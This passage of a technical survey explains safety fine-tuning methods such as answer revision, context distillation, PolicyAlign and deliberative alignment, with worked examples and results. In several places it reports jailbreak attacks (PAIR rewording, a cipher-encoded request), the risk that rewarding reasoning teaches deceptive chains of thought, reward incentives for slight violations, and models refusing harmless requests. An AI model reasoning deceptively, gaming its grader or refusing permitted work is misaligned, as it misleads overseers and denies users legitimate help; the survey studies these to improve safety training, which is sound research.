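None of this shows that revising an unsafe answer is better than leaving it out of the training data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) compared the two in *GR-SAP*. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless material, such as school mathematics, often makes it less safe. To prevent this, the researchers had the model write safety-related requests and answer them. A classifier marked the unsafe answers, which the researchers either dropped or revised. They then mixed the results into the later training as a tenth of the data.

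Averaged over five later training tasks, 5.99% of Llama 3's answers to harmful test prompts were unsafe when the answers marked unsafe were kept unchanged, 4.99% when they were dropped, and 0.58% when they were revised. OLMo 2 was much safer to begin with, and the difference between dropping (0.55%) and revising (0.50%) was negligible.

The Llama result fits Epifano's finding that correcting bad medical answers works better than deleting them. Fang and colleagues suggest that the marked prompts lie near the limits of what the model handles safely, so it learns the most from good answers to them. They also gave these prompts extra weight in training. Marked answers were usually less than a tenth of the generated data, but they made up half of the safety examples used in training when there were enough of them. Some of the benefit therefore comes from choosing hard prompts, and human-written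 answers to the same prompts might have worked as well.

They measured harmful answers and accuracy on the later tasks, but not over-refusal. This gap matters because one of their example failures is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Under a policy that permits violent fiction, that answer would be correct, and a model trained to refuse such requests would do well on their test but frustrate novelists.

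Revised answers can also teach a model unfamiliar principles quickly. In another part of *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 revised answers to real chat prompts. They chose principles the model was unlikely to have been trained on already, such as avoiding a human-centred view of the world. The model's average score on these principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, without any principles in its prompt. Training the same model with DPO on pairs of original and revised answers raised the score only to 1.70. This is weak evidence against DPO, because the researchers used a twentieth of the SFT learning rate and trained for fewer passes.

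The high score may also overstate the fine-tuned model's quality. When Bell and colleagues ran fine-tuned models through the critique procedure again, the final answers were sometimes worse than an ordinary model's. They suspect that the models had learned to imitate the look of a good answer, for instance by naming principles, so their self-scoring missed the underlying faults. Anthropic has separately studied what else a model learns from answers rewritten using its constitution.

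### Where the principles come from

Bai and colleagues describe their choice of 16 principles as fairly ad hoc, and many of the principles overlap. The number of principles had no clear effect on how harmless the revisions were, though the researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied answers. The content of the list may still matter, since all 16 principles dealt with harm in some form.

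In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared two lists with very different content. An existing method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers principles from people's choices between pairs of answers, but a choice can have many explanations. In one example, a user complained of having "a flurk in my glooben", and people preferred the longer of two replies asking for clarification. In their written reasons, they objected to the dismissive tone of the shorter reply, which had asked the user to rephrase "in English". Their choice alone might suggest instead that they like detail.

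The new method starts from such written reasons and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. A language model turns each statement into one or more candidate principles. Software groups similar candidates, the model summarizes each group, and a scoring step selects five principles from each source. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. People who rated the principles one at a time had no clear preference, so the appeal seems to come from the list as a whole.

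Bell and colleagues then trained a copy of Mistral-7B with each list. An instruction-following Mistral model wrote the critiques and revisions for 2,000 prompts, and a round of DPO followed. On 100 provocative prompts, the model trained with the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the model trained with principles inferred from choices alone. Scores for general knowledge and social bias were almost the same.

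The lists of principles help explain the gap. The principles inferred from choices cover clarity, structure, detail and politeness, but not harm. The new list includes a principle against false or harmful information and another about ethical standards. In both cases the revision prompt included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, but this did not make up for the missing principles. A model that revises answers against a style guide will mostly improve their style. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, however, so a test with independent labellers would be more convincing.

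### Finding the broken rule

Even with a good list of critiques, a model wastes effort if it picks from the list at random. A critique about gender bias will do little to improve an answer that explains how to spy on a partner. In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up which rule an answer breaks, rewrites the answer using that rule, and checks the result.

The lookup is geometric. The system stores each policy as a small set of directions, *U*, in a space of 256 dimensions, and it turns the request and answer together into an arrow of length one, *z*. The match between them is

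*e* = ‖*U*ᵀ*z*‖²

An answer's match with a policy is the squared length of the part of the answer's arrow that lies along the policy's directions. It ranges from 0, when the arrow is perpendicular to all of those directions, to 1, when it lies entirely within them. In a toy example with three dimensions, if a policy covers the first two axes, an answer at (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a match of 0.6² = 0.36, and an answer at (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a match of 1. Training moves unsafe answers towards the policies they violate. In a sample of 400 unsafe answers, the average match was 0.62 for policies that annotators had marked as broken and 0.10 for all the others.

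A component called the assessor classifies the answer as safe or unsafe based on the pattern of matches. If the answer is unsafe, the system passes the text of the best-matching policies to a rewriter, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The assessor checks the new answer, and if it fails, the rewriter runs again with the policies that still match. If no answer passes after a fixed number of attempts, the system sends a refusal.

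After one rewrite, the assessor accepted 99.1% of the answers it had marked as unsafe. The same assessor had selected the rewriter's training examples, so the rewriter had learned to write what the assessor accepts, and this figure alone is weak evidence of quality.

Bei and colleagues also report a stricter test, in which two outside models, o3 and GPT-5.2, rated each rewrite individually from 1 to 4 on safety, on how much legitimate information it kept from the original, and on how well it served any legitimate part of the request. A rewrite passed if it scored at least 3 on every scale that applied.

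| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Safe help | Passed every applicable scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained for the task | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by the PolicyMem assessor | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 77% |

PolicyMem's 77% is far below 99.1%, but the outside judges gave its rewrites an average of 3.98 out of 4 for safety, which suggests that the assessor had not been approving unsafe answers. The rewrites lost most of their marks for helpfulness, where the average was below the pass mark. Training against the assessor made the small model much safer than before, and somewhat safer than GPT-4o's teaching did, but no more helpful. This is to be expected, since the assessor checks only for violations.

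PolicyMem repairs answers before they reach the user, and Bei and colleagues did not retrain a chatbot on the repaired answers. A developer could save them as replacement responses, but would need a second filter for helpfulness. In the private-messages case, an assessor trained on categories of harm would probably accept a bare refusal, since it breaks no prohibition. The roughly one in a thousand answers that still fail after every attempt are better sent to a human writer than added to the training data as automatic refusals.

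## Context distillation: answering under a safety prompt, then removing it

Context distillation starts with only a request and a prompt containing instructions or examples of good behaviour, and the model later learns to answer the same way without the prompt. Unlike critique and revision, it doesn't require a bad answer to start from.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in these conversations, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because doing so suited the character. However, a prompt this long takes up space in the context window (the text a model can take in at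 once), and processing it requires computing time and memory.

Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would not have the same effect as context distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64, because the list it learned begins with 1. Likewise, fine-tuning on 14 polite conversations teaches a model to predict those conversations, whereas the developer wants it to behave as if it had just read them.

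### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The model with the prompt is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Write *C* for the prompt, *X* for a piece of text, *p*₀ for the original model and *p*_θ for the student, whose weights θ change during training. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token *v*, with teacher probabilities *P* and student probabilities *Q*, it is

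KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log( *P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*) )

For every possible token, the formula takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the teacher's probability for that token. The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Take the private-messages case again. Suppose the answer has begun with "I" and only two tokens can follow. The numbers are invented.

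| Next token | Teacher, with the prompt | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| can | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence from the teacher | | 1.15 | 0.04 |

Before training, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or 1.354 − 0.208.

A simpler version of the method doesn't use the probabilities. The developer samples an answer from the teacher, deletes the prompt and runs SFT on the answer. In the example, nine samples in ten would contain "can't" and the tenth would contain "can", and SFT would raise the probability of whichever token was sampled. Averaged over many samples of the same next token, SFT pushes the student in the same direction as matching the probabilities, because the expected SFT loss is the KL divergence plus a constant. Matching the probabilities needs much less data, but sampling produces an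 ordinary replacement response that a reviewer can read, and the developer can discard the one answer in ten that goes wrong.

Askell and colleagues trained models to match the next-token probabilities of a prompted model. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on a mixture of general text and Stack Exchange questions and answers, with the prompt in front. At each position, they stored the 50 highest probabilities and the sum of the rest. They then trained models of every size on these numbers, so only the largest learned from a prompted copy of itself.

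Distillation lowered the toxicity of the models' text about as much as the prompt did. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation loses a little quality.

### Llama 2's safety prompts

In 2023, Meta used the sampling version for the safety training of Llama 2. It put a short "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", in front of requests meant to provoke unsafe behaviour. Meta generated many variants of the preprompt automatically from templates, using adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise". It then fine-tuned the model on the requests and the model's own answers, without the preprompt. Meta wanted to improve answers to difficult requests quickly, then refine them further with RL.

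Annotators had labelled the requests by type of risk, so Meta could also give the model a template for answering each type. For requests about crime, the model was to address any immediate danger, refuse, mention any legal alternatives, and invite the user to rephrase. A generic preprompt raised the scores from Meta's safety reward model, and adding a template raised them further.

Meta's printed example is less convincing than the scores. A user asks for a silly guide to persuade someone that the moon landing was faked. With a generic preprompt, the model declines and states that the landing was real. With the misinformation template, which calls for evidence against the false claim, the model makes general remarks about fact-checking and never mentions the moon.

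Meta also found that the method made the model less helpful on harmless requests and led to more false refusals. One user asked whether the Republican Party's elephant means that its members are fat and lazy. Without the preprompt, the model traced the symbol to the cartoonist Thomas Nast, but with it, the model objected to political stereotyping and never explained the elephant. Another user asked, "Why do people think I like fried chicken?" and, instead of an answer, got a warning against assumptions based on race.

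Meta therefore used context distillation only on adversarial requests. Even there, it could make a good answer vaguer, because the model relied too heavily on the preprompt and gave generic concerns. So Meta scored the original and new answers with the safety reward model and kept the new one only if it scored higher. This preserved the large gains on requests that the model had handled badly and limited the harm to other answers.

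A filter of this kind misses whatever its score does not measure. In a separate experiment on the amount of safety data, Meta gave models a persona with strong opinions about pizza and invited them out for a slice after work. A model trained without safety data accepted in character, scoring 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. A model trained with all the safety data declined, saying that such opinions were unsuitable for a professional setting, and scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. A filter that compared only safety scores would have kept the refusal. Meta did not apply context distillation to harmless requests like this one, but a developer working on flagged turns might do so by accident, because some flagged turns are harmless.

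Newer models have the same weakness. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to remind Qwen3-4B, a small open model, not to answer questions that violate regulations. It then handled 78% of harmful requests safely, up from 66%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 12.5%. A student that copied the prompted model perfectly would copy those refusals too. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the rules outside the model and train it to look them up when a request seems to call for them. After RL, their version of Qwen3-4B handled 99% of harmful requests safely, with over-refusal back at 6.0%.

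### Training on the student's own answers

A student model that learns from stored answers is trained to continue good openings written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own. If it starts with "Sure, you could", the stored answers don't show it how to recover. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, deal with it by having the student write the training text:

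1. The student answers a request without the prompt.
2. The teacher, which has the prompt, reads the request and the student's answer. At each position it computes probabilities for the next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

In the private-messages case, suppose the student begins with "Sure". A teacher with the invented policy in its context would probably give "Sure" a low probability and "I" a high one, so the student learns to begin differently. After "Sure, you could", the teacher might give "ask" a higher probability than "check", which teaches the student to recover from its own bad start.

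This procedure never stores a replacement response, so nobody has to write one, but reviewers also have nothing to approve. The closest substitute is to sample some of the teacher's answers and read them.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including a "safety" task that was mostly recognising hateful posts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 69.1% right without a prompt, 72.7% with one, 77.0% after ordinary context distillation and 78.1% after the on-policy version. The last difference is small, and the ordinary version scored slightly higher on one of the three models tested. On-policy training did more to prevent forgetting. When they distilled the safety prompt into a smaller Qwen model, its accuracy on unrelated medical questions was about four points higher with the on-policy version than with the ordinary one.

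### PolicyAlign: from a policy to a trained model

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use this procedure to train a model directly on a written policy. They argue that policies often appear long before anyone has collected good examples of how to follow them. For their general tests, they rewrote a generative AI risk profile from NIST, the US standards agency, as instructions to a model. They then give the policy to a strong model, which generates requests that would violate it, so nobody has to collect real ones.

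Many of these invented requests are useless for training, because the student already handles them safely or because they make little sense. Wu and colleagues rank them by a policy-sensitivity score. For each request *x*, the student answers without the policy (*y*_S) and the teacher answers with it (*y*_T). The score is

*s*(*x*) = ℓ(*y*_S | *x*) − ℓ(*y*_T | *x*)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the student, without the policy, gives to an answer. Suppose the student's own answer about reading the partner's messages averages −0.4 per token and the teacher's refusal averages −1.9. The score is 1.5, which is a good reason to train on that request. If the teacher's answer averaged −0.6, the score would be only 0.2, since the policy would hardly have changed anything.

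The score measures how much the policy changes the answer, not whether the change is an improvement, so a request that the teacher refuses for no good reason could score just as high. Still, using the highest-scoring requests made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more resistant to attacks than using randomly chosen ones. It resisted 88% rather than 74% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and 84% rather than 72% of those in Fortress, which covers threats to public safety.

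Training on the selected requests minimizes

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( *p*_θ(· | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ *p*_T(· | *x*, *C*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here *C* is the policy, *p*_T is the teacher, and E is the average over requests and the answers *y* that the student samples. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Fifty training steps were enough for the general policy, and a model with 7 billion parameters took about 10 hours on one A100 graphics chip or the equivalent.

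### Why the direction of the KL matters

Askell and colleagues use the forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first and weights each difference between the two models by the teacher's probabilities. PolicyAlign uses the reverse KL divergence, with the student first and its probabilities as the weights. The two directions produce different students when the student cannot match the teacher exactly or when training stops early.

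The invented example below treats each whole answer as a single choice. The teacher splits its probability almost evenly between a hard refusal and a safe completion and hardly ever helps with the spying.

| Answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.980 |
| Safe completion | 0.499 | 0.400 | 0.019 |
| Help with spying | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL | | 0.22 | 1.29 |
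| Reverse KL | | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Student A scores better under forward KL. It still gives both safe answers but helps with spying one time in five, and the penalty for that is tiny because the teacher gives the unsafe answer almost no weight. Reverse KL gives the better score to student B, which almost never does anything unsafe but rarely gives the safe completion.

Wu and colleagues chose reverse KL for the first of these reasons. In their view, a safe model does not need to reproduce every good answer its teacher might give, as long as it stops giving bad ones. However, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a set of safety principles in the prompt made the teacher's answers too short and too cautious, and that reverse KL exaggerated this in the student. It proposes retraining the teacher first. Some of the training examples pair the principles with the model's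 original answers, so that it learns to keep its usual style when the principles are present. Others are safe answers from stronger models, rewritten by the base model in its own words.

Researchers have not settled on which direction of KL divergence to use. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, while *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL. For replacement responses, reverse KL poses the more awkward risk, because a student model that has collapsed into hard refusals still scores very well on a test of harmful requests.

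### How well the on-policy version works

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unsafe rate in the table is an average over four sets of harmful requests. XSTest again measures over-refusal, and MATH tests competition mathematics.

| Version | Unsafe answers | XSTest requests answered | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
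| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| SFT on policy-based demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than SFT. Its main advantage was that it preserved the model's other behavior, whereas SFT lowered the model's mathematics score by 13 points and more than doubled its refusals of harmless requests. Tests with policies for particular professions gave similar results. After training on a code of conduct for financial analysts, the PolicyAlign model still answered 99% of harmless finance questions, compared with 86% for the SFT model.

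The demonstrations came from another, stronger model, and training on unfamiliar text could by itself explain the loss in mathematical ability, so these results do not show that SFT itself caused it. A fairer comparison would test on-policy training against SFT on the student's own prompted answers, similar to the SFT Meta used.

Fu and colleagues ran that comparison on five reasoning models. For SFT they used ThinkSafe, an existing method that samples the model's own answers under a prompt steering it towards refusal, then discards the unsafe ones. On average, their on-policy method, OPSA, scored 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning and coding. On the larger Qwen3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, the gain on the combined measure was only 0.3 points. OPSA's teacher also had a second prompt that encouraged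 helpfulness on harmless requests. ThinkSafe had no equivalent, which could explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues later ran both methods on three models, and their results are less favourable to OPSA. On all three, OPSA was safer than ThinkSafe but refused more innocent requests (10.6% against 2.6% on Qwen3-1.7B, for example). Reasoning scores were about equal. There is therefore fairly good evidence that on-policy training makes a model safer, but mixed evidence that it avoids over-refusal better than SFT on the model's own answers.

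Part of the safety gain probably comes from the first few words of an answer. Fu and colleagues found that the safety prompt changed the teacher's probabilities most in the first ten tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT gives these tokens no more weight than any others, while on-policy training focuses mostly on tokens where the teacher and student disagree.

Much of that disagreement is unrelated to safety, however. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, about 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the total divergence, and roughly half of the divergence at those tokens came from punctuation, function words and other differences that did not affect safety. They therefore trained only on tokens where the teacher's answer became more cautious, such as "but", "check" or "illegal", and adjusted the length of the student's answers during training. Qwen3-1.7B responded safely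 to 91% of harmful requests when trained on about 2% of the tokens, compared with 83% when trained on all of them, and over-refusal barely changed. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, safety rose much further, but over-refusal went from 5% to 15%. A word list like this suits hard refusals. In the private-messages case, the offer to help the user talk to their partner contains few words that would count as safety-related, so the student would learn little of it.

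### What the prompt cannot teach

In context distillation, the student can learn only what the prompt already makes the teacher do. If the policy leads the teacher to lecture the worried user, the student learns to lecture too, and if the teacher would still explain how to get into the partner's phone, the student gets no correction. The policy also doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, such as what a counsellor knows about abusive partners. Deliberative alignment also trains the student on written reasoning about the policy, but it still depends on what a model can work out from the policy's text.

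PolicyAlign seems to break this limit, since the trained student gave unsafe answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the original model with the policy in its prompt. The prompted model answered almost every direct harmful request safely, and nearly all its failures were on disguised ones. The student may have learned from the safe answers to direct requests and applied that learning to disguised ones. The moving average also improves the teacher during training. Neither effect would help with requests that the teacher gets wrong throughout training.

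To test for this limit before training, a developer can measure what Fu and colleagues call the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with three prompts each. The flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and in every model a higher flip rate led to a safer student. The three prompts would fall in this order by chance one time in six for a single model, but only about one time in 200 for all three models.

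A developer can do the same with flagged turns by running each one again with the policy in the prompt and reading the new answers. Reading them is important because a needless lecture counts as a success in the flip rate. If most answers are good, context distillation is a cheap way to teach the model. Those that are still bad need a human writer, a stronger writer model or a clearer policy.

Long conversations need particular care. Wu and colleagues tested only single requests, and Liu and colleagues found that the teacher becomes less able to steer an answer back to safety as the student's unsafe opening gets longer. Their method starts with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones only when the teacher can steer at least three quarters of them back to safety. The teacher may have similar trouble when a chatbot has been giving in to a user for several turns. In that case, the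 developer could cut the conversation at the first reply that went wrong and train from there.

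## Generating answers and reasoning from a written policy

Context distillation trains a model to answer as if a policy were in its prompt, but a short answer shows little of the policy behind it. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, also trains the model on the reasoning that connects the policy to the answer. The method is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, including o1 and o3.

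### From policy to training example

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) outlines the procedure, and Rodriguez, in *Inside Deliberative Alignment*, adds some of the details:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect conversations that end in a possibly unsafe request, and label each with a safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour.
3. Put the full policy for that category into the system prompt, with short summaries of the policies for the other categories. Instruct the model to cite the passages that apply and to respond accordingly.
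4. Sample the model's reasoning and answer.
5. Have a judge model, which also has the policy, score them, and keep only those with high scores.
6. Delete the policy from the input.
7. Fine-tune the helpful model on the rest, with the conversation as the input and the reasoning and answer as the target.
8. Apply RL, with the judge model scoring new answers against the policy.

Sorting by category keeps the prompt short, since the complete policies are very long. It also makes accurate labels important. If a classifier filed the private-messages request under harassment instead of privacy, the model would have only a summary of the rule it needed.

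The judge reads the reasoning in step 5 but not in step 8. Rodriguez explains that rewarding the reasoning during RL could teach the model to write deceptive reasoning that satisfies the judge while the answer stays unsafe.

People write the policy but none of the answers. In the paper that accompanied the announcement, OpenAI defends this by arguing that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label data for them, so human expertise is better used for evaluation.

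With the invented policy in its system prompt, a model might reason about the private-messages request like this:

> The user wants to read their partner's messages in secret. The policy forbids helping anyone gain covert access to another person's messages, so I can't explain how. The policy also requires me to help with the worry behind the request. The partner has been distant for weeks, so I should offer to help the user bring that up.

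The answer might then resemble the careful human writer's, with one sentence that declines and a few that help. A judge applying both lines of the policy would accept this answer and reject one that only refuses.

### What the reasoning adds

Write *c*₁, *c*₂, … for the tokens of the reasoning, and *x* and *y* as before for the conversation and the answer. The SFT loss becomes

L = − Σₜ log p(*c*ₜ | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

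The first sum covers the reasoning. Since *x* no longer contains the policy, the model can lower this sum only by learning to produce the relevant rules from memory. The second sum trains the model to write an answer that follows from the reasoning. Training on the answer alone drops the first sum and removes *c* from the second.

Suppose the target were only "I can't help you read their messages without their knowledge", followed by an offer to talk. Several rules would fit that answer. The model might learn to refuse anything about a partner's phone, a rule that wouldn't cover an employer who wants to track an employee in secret. Or it might learn to refuse anything about private messages, and then turn away a user who wants to protect their own. Including the reasoning in the target gives the model the actual rule, which is about covert access to other people's messages, accounts and devices.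 OpenAI argues more generally that a model that learns only from labelled answers has to infer the policy from them, which takes more data and leaves it with poorly placed boundaries.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering the harmless requests in XSTest. It also reports strong generalization to kinds of safety scenario outside the training data. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from training on the policy, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the jailbreaks in the test were designed against models without this training, and he expects new ones aimed at o1's reasoning.

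OpenAI's printed example shows the method's strength and a weakness in the answers it produced. A user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments on a porn site without being traced by the police. The model decodes the request, detects the trick, and reasons that running such a site may be legal but that the policy forbids helping someone avoid the police. It then answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." This follows OpenAI's style guidelines for a hard refusal, but the owner of a legal site would learn nothing about ordinary ways to take payments.

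### Safe-completion training

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described a revision of the method that the company used for GPT-5. With the earlier SFT prompt, the model had to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new prompt offers three response modes: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and alternatives.

The change was made because a model trained on when to refuse relies too heavily on how a request is worded. When a user posed o3 an engineering problem asking for the current, battery and wire length needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away, it gave full specifications. When the request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", it refused outright. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even from the engineering version, but pointed the user to fireworks standards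 and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The RL reward changed as well. OpenAI had previously rewarded an answer according to whether it correctly refused. The new reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score *s* runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with borderline answers in between. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. The scores below are invented.

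| Answer to the private-messages request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to get into the partner's phone | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Declines, and suggests how to start a conversation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Declines, but mentions that locked phones often show message previews | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

A reward for correct refusal would score a bare refusal as highly as the answer that helps the user start a conversation. Multiplying the scores gives the helpful answer a higher reward, but it also gives a mildly unsafe hint four times the reward of a bare refusal. A model that cannot produce a good alternative therefore has some incentive to violate the policy slightly.

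Yuan and colleagues tested the new training on two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's. Both had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts whose intent was unclear and about as safe on the rest, except that it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly low in severity, as the reward would lead one to expect.

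Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and unclear prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the grading rules, under which a hard refusal scores 1 and an answer with concrete, appropriate alternatives scores 3, so human ratings are a useful check. Three to five reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. The share of answers with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

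The experiment changed the SFT targets and the RL reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer who collects better replacement responses but doesn't run RL would probably see a smaller gain. Private and sensitive information was also only one of four topics in the 9,000 prompts, and more than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing.

### Beam and reasoning that does not recite the policy

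OpenAI wants the model's reasoning to refer to the policy text. The Reflection Team removed such references from the training data for Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

The first half of Reflection's procedure is close to OpenAI's. A model with the safety policy in its system prompt writes several versions of the reasoning and answer for each request, and a judge discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A separate model then rewrites the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety principles. In the private-messages case, "The policy forbids helping anyone gain covert access" might become "Reading someone's messages behind their back would violate their privacy". Reflection then removes the policy from the system prompt and trains on the result.

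There is a good case for the rewrite. Once the policy is gone from the prompt, "the policy forbids" refers to a document that the model cannot check, and the model could start citing rules that it misremembers or that the developer has since changed. The rewrite probably loses some precision, because a principle such as respect for privacy does not specify exactly what the developer allows, whereas the policy's own wording might.

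In conversations with several turns, Reflection rewrites and trains on only the last turn. The earlier turns can contain violations, so the model learns to recover after violating the policy. This also prepares it for attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. A flagged conversation could therefore yield a second training example, in addition to the one cut at the first bad reply. The second example would keep the bad replies in the input and train the model only on a good answer to the user's next request.

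Reflection built the dataset in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts that made the model behave harmfully or refuse too much, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final SFT dataset. Reflection used that dataset to train a separate model specializing in alignment and safety, not Beam as a whole, and later combined this model with one trained for coding and reasoning.

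RL followed SFT here too, but the reward was cruder than OpenAI's. On a harmful request, an answer passes if it either refuses or redirects the user, so a bare refusal earns as much as a helpful alternative. RL also used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During RL, the specialist model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Combining the two models restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the rise in refusals. On Reflection's own conversation test, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

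### Which prompts and teachers work

Researchers outside the large companies usually train a smaller model on reasoning from a strong open model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) names deliberative alignment as the first method of aligning reasoning models with selected reasoning data, and lists STAR-1 among its successors. STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples, each with a harmful request, detailed reasoning and a clear refusal.

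A small training set can be enough, but only if its reasoning is good. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) first tried the simplest approach, which was to give the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak templates. They kept 1,000 responses that a safety classifier had labeled safe and added 100 answers to harmless questions. They then trained four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on this data and attacked them with PAIR, a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The attack still succeeded 63% of the time.

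Zhang and colleagues read the training data to find out why, and identified five faults in the reasoning:

- It never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It wavers over whether to grant the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking framing, such as a role the user has asked the model to play.
- It gives away harmful details while explaining the danger.
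- It concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer complies anyway.

Reasoning that wavered over the user's framing reduced safety the most. In the private-messages case, the user might ask the chatbot to answer as a film detective. The reasoning would rule out spying on the partner, then leave open whether a detective could at least describe the job. No single sentence is harmful, so such examples passed the safety filter, and their share of the data rose from 33% to 66% as the filter removed worse ones. Removing examples with the other four faults did not make a 7-billion-parameter model any safer. Removing the wavering examples as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

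But that left only 6.6% of the data. Giving DeepSeek-R1 a prompt that prevented the faults was more efficient. The table compares several kinds of training data, with results averaged over the four models.

| Safety training data | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
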